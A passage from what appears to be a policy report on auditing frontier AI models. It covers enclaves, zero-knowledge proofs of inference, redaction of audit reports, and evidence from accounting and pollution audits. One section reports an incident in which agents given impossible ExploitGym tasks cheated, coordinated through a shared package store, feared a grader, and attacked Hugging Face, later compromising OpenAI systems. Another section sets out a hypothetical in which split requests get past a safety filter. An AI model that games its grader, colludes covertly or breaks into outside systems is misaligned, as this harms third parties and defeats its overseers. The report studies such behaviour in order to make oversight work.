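An enclave also requires everyone to trust the company that made the chip and manages its signing keys. Enclaves give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware, which matters if the audited company owns the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips. Readers can then rely on whichever maker they trust, which makes a false result less likely, but the risk of a leak rises because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose the model.

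An enclave that releases only an overall score reveals very little about the model, but it also keeps the auditor from reading the worst answers or following up on strange ones. This kind of enclave therefore suits fixed tests better than red-teaming.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In an audit, the company can use one to prove that a calculation on its hidden model gave a certain result. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

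*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called ZkAudit. The company first publishes cryptographic commitments to its training data and finished model, which hide both from outsiders but prevent the company from swapping them later. It then proves, one batch of data at a time, that training on the committed data produced the committed model. An auditor can then send the company any calculation to run on the data or the model. The company publishes the answer with a proof, which anyone can check in about a hundredth of a second.

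To make a proof, the company rewrites the calculation as a very large set of equations between whole numbers. Take division with rounding, a step that occurs constantly in training. To show that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the company has to find a remainder r for which

2a + c = 2c·b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

If a is 17 and c is 5, the correct answer is 3, and the equation holds with r = 9. A company that answered 4 would need r = −1, which the rule forbids. If it answered 2, it would need r = 19, which is too large. The proof system combines all the equations into polynomials and checks them at random points. A false answer has a negligible chance of passing, and the checker never sees a, b or c.

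Waiwitlikhit and colleagues kept audit costs low, but they tested only small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking whether the recommender was unfairly ranking a film low, to within one percentage point, cost $10.59. Checking 1,020 training images against a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, involved training the recommender twice to see how a change to its inputs would affect its recommendations. The paper compares this with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit, but a financial audit covers a whole company rather than one film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took up to 328 seconds.

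ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which some developers treat as a secret. It does not detect poisoned data, so if someone tampered with the training data before the company committed to it, the proof would still be valid.

### Proofs for large language models

Most later systems leave out training and prove only that a model gave a particular answer, which takes far less computation. zkLLM, also from 2024, could prove an answer from a language model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM at 388 seconds for a model with seven billion parameters. The same paper proposes checking only a sample of the calculation, which takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

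*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed specifically for audits. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how reliably the model refuses harmful requests, and which scores will pass. The company then commits to its model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. Finally, the company proves the model's score.

Two systems from November 2026 are much closer to commercial use. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the company's system, FlashProve, as a way for a provider to prove that a response came from the model it had committed to. Solberg (2026) presents the other system in *Sable* and compares the two.

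| System | Largest model | Speed | Hides the parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit, 2024 | Small image and film models | Up to 328 seconds per training step on one image | Yes |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per answer | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, November 2026 | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
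| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and FlashProve 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Proving every answer would be very expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that rate, testing a system with five hundred requests for attack software would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU.

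However, each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's parameters, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. He recommends the system for models whose parameters are already public.

FlashProve hides the parameters, but by default each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice of what comes next. That would be enough for a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question, but not for a long reply that might contain dangerous instructions. An optional setting checks every token against a looser standard. Even then, a shortened reply passes as a complete one, so a company could cut off an answer just before it became dangerous. FlashProve also does not check the random choices that chatbots usually make between likely words. Its designers have a computer-checked proof that the underlying method is secure, but they have only tested the software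 that implements it.

Both systems also have to replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes its behaviour slightly. Sable's version of one model chose a different next token from the original in 13.7% of cases. FlashProve's version did so in 6.8% of cases on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The proof applies to the whole-number version, so it describes the product only if the company sells that version.

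Proving how a company trained a frontier model is still a research problem. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that laws that single out models by the computing power used in training must rely on developers' own reports, because no technical check exists. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image model.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties want to rely on cryptography alone, and enclaves when they are willing to trust the hardware. This advice probably still holds for most audits, since enclaves are much faster and can run almost any test.

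### What a valid proof leaves open

An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can show that a chosen test, run on a committed model, gave a stated result, but not that the test was a good one. Suppose a company proves that its model refused 490 of 500 requests for attack software. The requests may all have been cruder than a real attacker's, or the scoring may be poor. If the scoring program counts every reply containing the word "sorry" as a refusal, a model that apologises and then writes the software will pass, and the proof will still be valid.

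Keeping the test questions secret also matters. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a valid proof on test data the company already knew may not hold for new data, and recommends test data that is independent of the model and its training. An auditor should therefore write new questions after the company has committed to its model, or keep the questions secret inside an enclave.

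The company may also sell a different model from the one it committed to. To rule that out, someone has to check the answers that customers receive, and there are several ways to do it:

- Schnabl and colleagues would run the product itself in an enclave. It would refuse to load a model whose hash did not match the audited one, and would attach a signed statement to every reply.
- With a system like FlashProve, the company could prove that a sample of customers' replies came from the committed model.
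- An auditor could rerun some of the recorded questions on separate machines and compare the answers. Small rounding differences between chips used to make this unreliable, but *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows how to predict and reproduce them exactly. The machines would need a copy of the model, so the company would have to protect them as carefully as its own.
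- Brundage and colleagues suggest a data diode, a link that lets information out of a data centre but not in. It could send a small, agreed signal that the centre was still running the audited model.

Each of these covers only the machines and replies it is applied to, so a company could still run another model elsewhere. The auditor should also ask for a commitment to the product's whole configuration, including the filters, standing instructions and tools, because these can change while the parameters stay the same.

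Waiwitlikhit and colleagues see these proofs as an alternative to third-party auditors, because a company can rarely find an outsider whom everyone trusts with its secrets. But someone still has to choose the test and interpret the result, and proofs about a model cannot replace documents and interviews.

### What a board could require now

| Method | Ready for a board to require? |
|---|---|
| Reading rooms and cleared teams | Yes |
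| Barriers between rival clients | Yes, with help for small audit firms |
| Company-run tests | Yes, where the auditor does not suspect deception |
| Remote environments | In pilots first for frontier models |
| AI summaries | Only alongside a check of the originals |
| Enclaves | For fixed tests on models that fit, and in pilots for the largest |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | Not yet, but companies could offer them voluntarily |
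| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | No |

The first three arrangements need no new technology, and Anthropic and OpenAI already let some outside evaluators work inside their companies. A board could start by writing down the details these arrangements depend on, such as who draws up the index of documents and when the company first sees the test questions.

The board could also use one piece of the cryptography right away by requiring every company to record a hash of the audited model and its configuration. Computing a hash takes little computing power, even for a very large model. An auditor could return months later, compute the hash of whatever was running, and see whether anything had changed. The auditor would have to do this on the company's premises and trust that the machine in front of them was the one serving customers, but the check would catch careless changes without exposing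 any secret.

Companies will prefer the methods that reveal least. Cen and Alur note that European regulators who handle personal data must limit themselves to what is necessary and proportionate, and a board could adopt a similar rule. A company could choose any method that let the auditor reach the same conclusion. If it insisted on a method that didn't, such as providing a single benchmark score when the auditor needed to read the answers, the auditor would record a refusal of access.

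## Who decides what an auditor may publish?

An auditor who has studied a company's secrets has to leave some of them out of the published report. Whoever decides what to leave out can also remove bad news, and readers may have no way to tell which cuts protect secrets. AI companies and their evaluators currently settle by contract what can be published. METR's recent reports on OpenAI and Anthropic describe terms that let the company cut almost anything that was not already public.

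### What a confidentiality agreement can hide

Brundage and colleagues write that companies can strongly influence what an assessment covers, when it happens and what the evaluator publishes. If an audit report doesn't mention a model's training data, readers can't tell from the report whether the auditor checked the data and found no problems, didn't check it, or promised not to discuss it. Manheim and colleagues want confidentiality agreements to be public so that readers know what an auditor may be unable to say.

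Publishing the agreement should do a company little harm, because it lists kinds of information, not the information itself. A board could require every accredited auditor to publish its agreement, so that a company could not avoid the rule by hiring a more accommodating auditor.

Manheim and colleagues also want auditors to report safety failures that the company has already fixed. They draw an analogy with financial auditing. If a company gives its auditor a false figure and corrects it when caught, readers of the accounts still need to know, because the false figure affects how far they should trust the others. Similarly, a developer that submits an unsafe model and waits for the audit to find the faults has not shown that it can build a safe one.

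The repair may also be shallow. A developer can train a model to refuse the requests the auditor tried, and users may then get around the refusal by rewording the request or undo it with further training. If nobody reports the failure, other developers don't learn what went wrong or what fixed it. Manheim and colleagues treat a record with no failures as a warning sign. A careful company will have caught some failures itself, so its auditor should expect to find reports of them.

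This rule could make companies less candid. A company that expects every fault to become public has a reason to show its auditor less, or to delay the audit until it has fixed its faults. The US accounting board, by contrast, keeps some criticisms from its inspections of audit firms secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. An AI board could limit the duty to serious failures, those that would have changed the auditor's conclusion if the company had not fixed them. For example, the auditor would report that the company had to rebuild a filter, but not that a checklist was missing a signature.

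METR has already done something like this with a company's written arguments. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR (2026) wrote a second review to cover them. METR published both, with an appendix on the differences, and recommends that readers use the first because it covers the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

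Manheim and colleagues accept some secrecy about safety, and expect auditors to be able to keep quiet about a protective measure that would stop working if people knew about it.

### Why companies want to see a draft

Companies have good reasons to read a report before the public does. The auditor may have misunderstood something, or may not realise that a harmless-looking number would help a competitor. A chart of how long an agent worked on each task, for example, could reveal how much computing power the company uses to run it.

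A draft can also lead to better evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. In their second draft, they warned that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. The investigators then traced a random sample of messages and estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

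Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured way to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. In practice, it can be hard to tell a correction from an attempt to influence the conclusions. If a draft says that a safeguard "failed", for example, the company could ask for "did not always perform as intended" and call the change a correction.

METR says it changed its report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It also says it knew, while drafting and negotiating redactions, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions. The disclosure is unusually frank, but readers still can't tell which sentences METR softened.

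If directors receive the full report, as Brundage and colleagues propose, they can see what management has cut from the public one. But directors may dislike bad publicity as much as management does, so a regulator with the full report is a stronger check.

### What METR could say about the attack on Hugging Face

The Hugging Face investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, published a detailed account. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw. The investigators cite an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to break into that way, which the test's designers had not intended.

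Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the grading worked.

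OpenAI let the investigators read the agents' unedited reasoning, talk to nine of its researchers in some depth, and use about $400,000 worth of its models to analyse the data. METR took no payment. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked. They also could not query the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not access either. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material because there was so much of it, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on that model.

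OpenAI had agreed in advance that METR could describe the investigation's scope and terms in general language. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and METR could say at the top of the report whether anything important was missing without an explanation. METR stated there that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

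Many of the cuts are easy to spot. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets. Readers of these have to rely on METR's interpretation of what the agent meant, and METR admits that it did not always understand the original. A note marks where OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the main model. Part of one agent's name is also missing, probably because it showed the size of the agent's budget.

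The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the following six days, when agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigation also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work.

METR has called for outside investigations that go further, including into the causes of an agent's behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. That is a fair defence of a narrow first report, but a company that controls the scope has less need to redact, because the auditor never learns the awkward facts. METR's list of what it was not allowed to investigate is therefore one of the most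 useful parts of its report.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since announced longer-term arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company instead shows this material to evaluators, who share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

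Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Their access is close to an employee's. Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions, which it describes as narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

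OpenAI followed in November 2026 by announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A company can remove a great deal from an auditor's report without having a veto. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the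 true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

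This is a legitimate reason, since a competitor would want to know why Anthropic's models were improving so quickly. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, and the public can't check. The published figures also leave a lot of room for disagreement. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

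METR tried to help readers with a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the cuts hard to describe clearly without revealing the secrets they protected. A board that required a public note of every cut would face the same problem.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public and a private version, and METR read both. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the two versions describe the effect of AI on the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two"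 would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could point out the difference between the private and public versions of the report only because it had read both. Publishing the doubt expressed in the private version seems unlikely to have revealed a trade secret.

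This suggests that auditors could judge the company's redactions, which doesn't require publishing the evidence. METR has also read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026). In a 2025 pilot, METR tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence.

A common format for redaction statements seems feasible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and carried one redaction statement for all four. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR negotiated the wording of cuts with OpenAI but had no one to appeal to. If they had failed to agree, METR could only have said so in its redaction statement.

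### When the company publishes the report

The audited company sometimes publishes the report itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it. They may first remove confidential information and anything that would create a serious security weakness, undermine public security or harm users. But they must send the complete report to the European Commission and their national regulator, with their reasons for each removal.

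A platform therefore can't hide a bad finding from its regulators by calling it confidential. They can read what it cut, and it has to defend the cuts to them. This is better than a private contract under which only the evaluator sees both versions. But the public doesn't get the platform's reasons, so ordinary readers have to rely on the regulators to object to an unjustified cut.

A company can also mislead people about a report without altering it. In 2020 the consultancy ORCAA audited only one of HireVue's hiring assessments. In January 2021 HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and argued that it did not support such a broad claim. Few people who read an announcement will check the original report, so an auditor needs some control over the company's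 summary as well as the report.

### One finding in three versions

Suppose a company claims its chatbot refuses requests for attack software. An auditor sends 200 such requests, each split into innocent-looking pieces over several messages, and the chatbot helps with 38 of them. The auditor traces the fault to the chatbot's filter, which the company trained on conversations written by an unreleased model. None of those conversations contained a split request.

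According to the records, the company's staff found the same weakness a month before release, and the head of product approved the release anyway. During the audit, the company retrains the filter. The auditor then writes 200 new split requests, and the chatbot complies with four of them.

| Part of the finding | Company's version | Regulator's version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 38 failures in 200, with every message | 38 failures in 200, with a description of the method | 38 failures in 200 "disguised requests" |
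| Cause | The training data, and how the unreleased model wrote it | The training data contained no split requests | The training data did not cover this kind of disguise |
| Decision to release | Names, dates and emails | Job titles, dates and the reason given | A senior manager knew of the weakness and approved the release |
| Repair | The new training method, and 4 failures in 200 | 4 failures in 200 after retraining | 4 failures in 200 after retraining |
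| Cuts | None | Exact messages, names and training method | The same, plus the method of disguise for 90 days |

The regulator's copy would leave out the exact messages and the training method, so a leak from the regulator would do less harm. If the regulator doubted the auditor's account, it could read the missing parts at the company's offices. Under the Digital Services Act's approach, the regulator would receive everything, which would make it easier to check the auditor but create another copy of the secrets to protect.

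The public version leaves out everything an attacker or competitor could use but keeps every finding that reflects badly on the company. Readers learn that the safeguard failed 19% of the time, that the company knew, and that the repaired filter still fails 2% of the time. A journalist could ask the company why it went ahead with the release, and a customer could decide whether the repaired filter is good enough.

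The company might prefer a different public version, such as "The auditor identified an opportunity to strengthen one safeguard, and we have now done so." This is true and reveals no secret, so a rule that only stopped companies from publishing falsehoods would allow it. The board's rules therefore have to cover what must stay in the report as well as what may be removed.

### Rules a board could set

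The right to redact "any non-public information" is too broad, because every new finding is non-public until the auditor publishes it. A board could allow redactions only for trade secrecy, security and privacy, the grounds in its model agreement. It could also list things that no company may cut, such as the auditor's conclusions, the number of failures, the limits on the auditor's access, and serious faults the company has since fixed. If a number is a trade secret, the auditor could give a range.

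Companies should also have to cut no more than necessary. In the example, replacing "split over several messages" with "disguised" hides the method, so the company has no reason to remove the whole sentence. METR's paraphrases of the agents' reasoning follow the same principle.

Each cut should have a public note giving the reason for it, the conclusion it affects, and the auditor's opinion on whether it leaves out anything important. In the example, one note might read: "Method of disguise removed for security until 1 September. The cut does not affect our conclusion." If the full note would reveal a secret, the auditor could report only that something was cut and which conclusion depends on it.

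The auditor also needs to record the company's comments on the draft. It could keep every requested change on file for the board and publish a list of the changes that affected a finding. A company that disagrees with a conclusion can publish a reply alongside the report. The company should not publish its own summary of the findings unless the auditor confirms it is fair, a rule that would have helped in the HireVue case.

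Without deadlines, a company could bury a report by reviewing it indefinitely. A reasonable timetable might be:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor sends the draft to the company |
| 10 | The company's corrections and proposed cuts are due |
| 15 | The auditor accepts the cuts or sends disputed ones to a referee |
| 25 | The referee decides |
| 30 | The auditor publishes |

If the company misses the deadline on day 10, it loses the right to propose cuts on commercial grounds. Security and privacy need more protection, because a careless publication would harm people who had no part in missing the deadline. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish, and a board could use the same period for a working attack on a model. The delay should apply only to the details of the attack, because customers need to know straight away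 that a safeguard is failing.

Neither side should choose the referee or pay them directly, and the referee should already have signed a confidentiality agreement. The board could appoint a small panel, with at least one member who understands how frontier models work. The referee would read the disputed passage in full, at the company's offices if necessary, and could restore it, approve a paraphrase or uphold the cut until a fixed date. Making the losing side pay for the hearing would discourage sweeping cuts and pointless objections.

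Using a referee means another person learns the secret and publication takes longer. A referee also might not have changed much in METR's study of Anthropic's research, because many of those cuts may have been justified. When a referee upholds cuts to the main evidence for a conclusion, the board could ask a second qualified auditor to read that evidence and say publicly whether they reach the same conclusion. This would be worth letting one more person see the secret where the evidence is ambiguous, as METR said much of Anthropic's was.

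A company might still refuse to let the auditor publish the report. The standard contract should therefore allow the auditor to announce that it has finished the audit and that the company has blocked publication, and to say whether the referee has ruled on the disputed passages. None of this would reveal a trade secret, and customers and regulators would know to ask for the report.

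## Do oversight boards make audits more truthful?

Rules about what an auditor may publish do little good if the auditor has already softened the findings to keep the client. Supporters of an oversight board hope it would prevent this. No AI audit board has a track record yet, so the evidence comes from audits of company accounts in the United States, factory pollution in India and hiring software in New York City.

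### Two boards for company accounts

In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the rules for companies' accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies' accounts, and it inspects and disciplines the audit firms.

Suppose a software company signs a three-year, $3 million contract and collects the full amount on the first day. FASB's rules determine how much of the payment the company can count as revenue in the first year. The PCAOB's rules determine what the auditor must do before accepting the company's figure, such as reading the contract and checking that the money arrived.

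Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse. Until then, audit firms had mostly reviewed one another's work. The PCAOB is a private nonprofit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, appoints its members and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee. The same law had a committee of each listed company's directors, instead of its managers, choose the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor.

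### How the PCAOB inspects an audit firm

The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors select some of the firm's recent audits, partly at random but often because something about the client looks risky. They read the auditors' working papers, question the people who wrote them, and decide whether the auditors had enough evidence for the opinion they signed. They do not repeat the audit.

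The firm sees a draft of the inspection report and has 30 days to dispute it. The most serious public findings, in Part I.A of the final report, concern audits in which the firm had too little evidence to support its opinion. The report describes what went wrong without naming the client. Part II covers weaknesses in how the firm manages its audits generally, such as partners supervising too many audits to check them properly. The PCAOB publishes these criticisms only if the firm fails to fix the problems within a year.

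This gives firms a strong reason to fix such weaknesses. But a company choosing an auditor can't read about one for at least a year, and never will if the firm fixes it in time.

A company's accounts can be correct even when its audit has a Part I.A finding. An article from NACD, an association of company directors, cites a count by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. The PCAOB inspected 4,668 audits by the largest firms from 2009 to 2022, and only 37 of the companies later had to make a major correction to their accounts. The count leaves out errors that nobody found, and an auditor who gathers too little evidence is more likely to miss errors.

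### Did anyone trust the accounts more?

When a company reports higher profits than expected, its share price usually rises, and it should rise further if investors believe the figure. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used this to test whether the PCAOB had made accounts more credible. Oversight began at different times for different companies, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspectors reached that auditor, so the researchers could compare companies already under oversight with companies still waiting for it.

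Once oversight began, share prices reacted more strongly to news about profits, and trading in response to annual reports increased. The staggered dates make this fairly strong evidence that oversight caused the change, because a shift in the general mood of the market would have affected both groups. But these reactions reflect investors' trust in the accounts, which could have risen without the accounts becoming more accurate, although investors stood to lose money if they were wrong.

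Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found less encouraging evidence among the companies that hire auditors. These companies did not treat the PCAOB's inspection reports as a useful sign of audit quality. They had learned more from the older reports, in which one audit firm reviewed another, mainly because those included information that the PCAOB does not make public. The older type of review also became less informative when the PCAOB began its inspections, because its scope shrank.

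Both findings could be right. Investors may trust audits more because inspectors exist, even if an inspection report doesn't help anyone choose between audit firms. For an AI board, the second finding is a reason to promptly publish criticisms of an audit firm's general methods. Such criticisms rarely contain a client's secrets, unlike the evidence from a particular audit.

### The stolen inspection lists

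KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, did badly in PCAOB inspections in the early 2010s. From 2015, it obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, first from a former PCAOB employee it had hired and later from one who still worked there. Senior partners had staff go back over the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived.

The scheme came to light in 2017, after a KPMG partner reported it. Prosecutors charged six people in 2018. In 2019, KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for the scheme and for cheating by its staff on training exams.

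The public can judge a firm's other audits from a few inspected ones only if the firm can't prepare those few in advance. KPMG got its oversight board's confidential inspection plans by recruiting the board's staff. An AI board would also have to keep secret which audits it will repeat and which test questions it will use. It could choose the audits at the last moment, tell very few people, and make its inspectors wait before they join a firm they have inspected. But some specialists would refuse to work for the board because of the waiting period, and the field has few of them.

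### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB has also come under pressure from the government. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that the House voted in 2025 to abolish it as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members, cut its budget and made it reduce staff.

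In June 2026, the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans to overhaul inspections and the quality control standard for audit firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). A 12-member council on modernising inspections followed in July. In August, the PCAOB was planning to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

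That month the PCAOB also published much better inspection results for the four largest firms, which audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2022 and 2023. At Ernst & Young, the figure fell from 37% to 5% in two years.

The firms may really have improved, but CLS Blue Sky Blog gives two reasons for doubt. The PCAOB published no study of how they did it, although it had published one for a smaller improvement the year before. The dates of the four reports also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the PCAOB's members or the SEC to remove findings that the inspectors had proposed, but calls this speculation.

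It calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as the latest one about once in 14,000 times. This assumes that inspectors chose audits the same way in both years. If they chose fewer risky ones in 2025, the rate could have fallen without any change in audit quality or any interference.

The public can't tell which explanation is right, because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret. An AI board should therefore publish how many findings its inspectors proposed and how many its members removed, with a reason for each removal. The figures wouldn't reveal anything about the audited companies' technology.

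### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors measure pollution on three visits a year and report to the factory and the state regulator.

The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator certified each audit team and reviewed its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. Firms that filed false reports could lose their certification. People propose much the same safeguards for AI auditors.

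Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly would have cost about $800 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They studied 473 factories over two years. About half, chosen by lottery, had to follow new rules:

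- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund that the researchers had raised.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got about $1,050 per audit, while the worst quarter got $700.

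The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the factories still under the old rules, to check how honest the ordinary audits were. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit. The colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

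Under the new rules, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, not simply a better choice of auditors. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of their particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat checks.

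The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules than under the old ones. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

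The average difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine, since other samples from the same factories were also very high.

### Which change made the auditors honest?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed one group of factories with only random assignment, another with only repeat checks, and so on. They had too few factories for that many groups.

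They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. A lottery does not help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. A generous fee from a central fund may not help if the factory can bribe the auditor and nobody repeats the readings. Repeat checks are weaker if factories still choose their auditors, because auditors known to be lenient will get more work.

Two findings offer clues about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the payments for accuracy began. Under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after the colleges had recently checked one of their factories, probably because they realised they could be checked again. But the researchers did not assign these differences at random, so something else may explain the results.

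The same regulator oversaw both groups of factories and could withdraw any auditor's certificate, so the experiment also did not test the effect of having a board. The new rules changed who chose and paid the auditor, and whether anyone checked the audits. An AI board that only accredited auditors would resemble Gujarat's old system, in which certified firms filed false reports for years.

### New York City's bias audits

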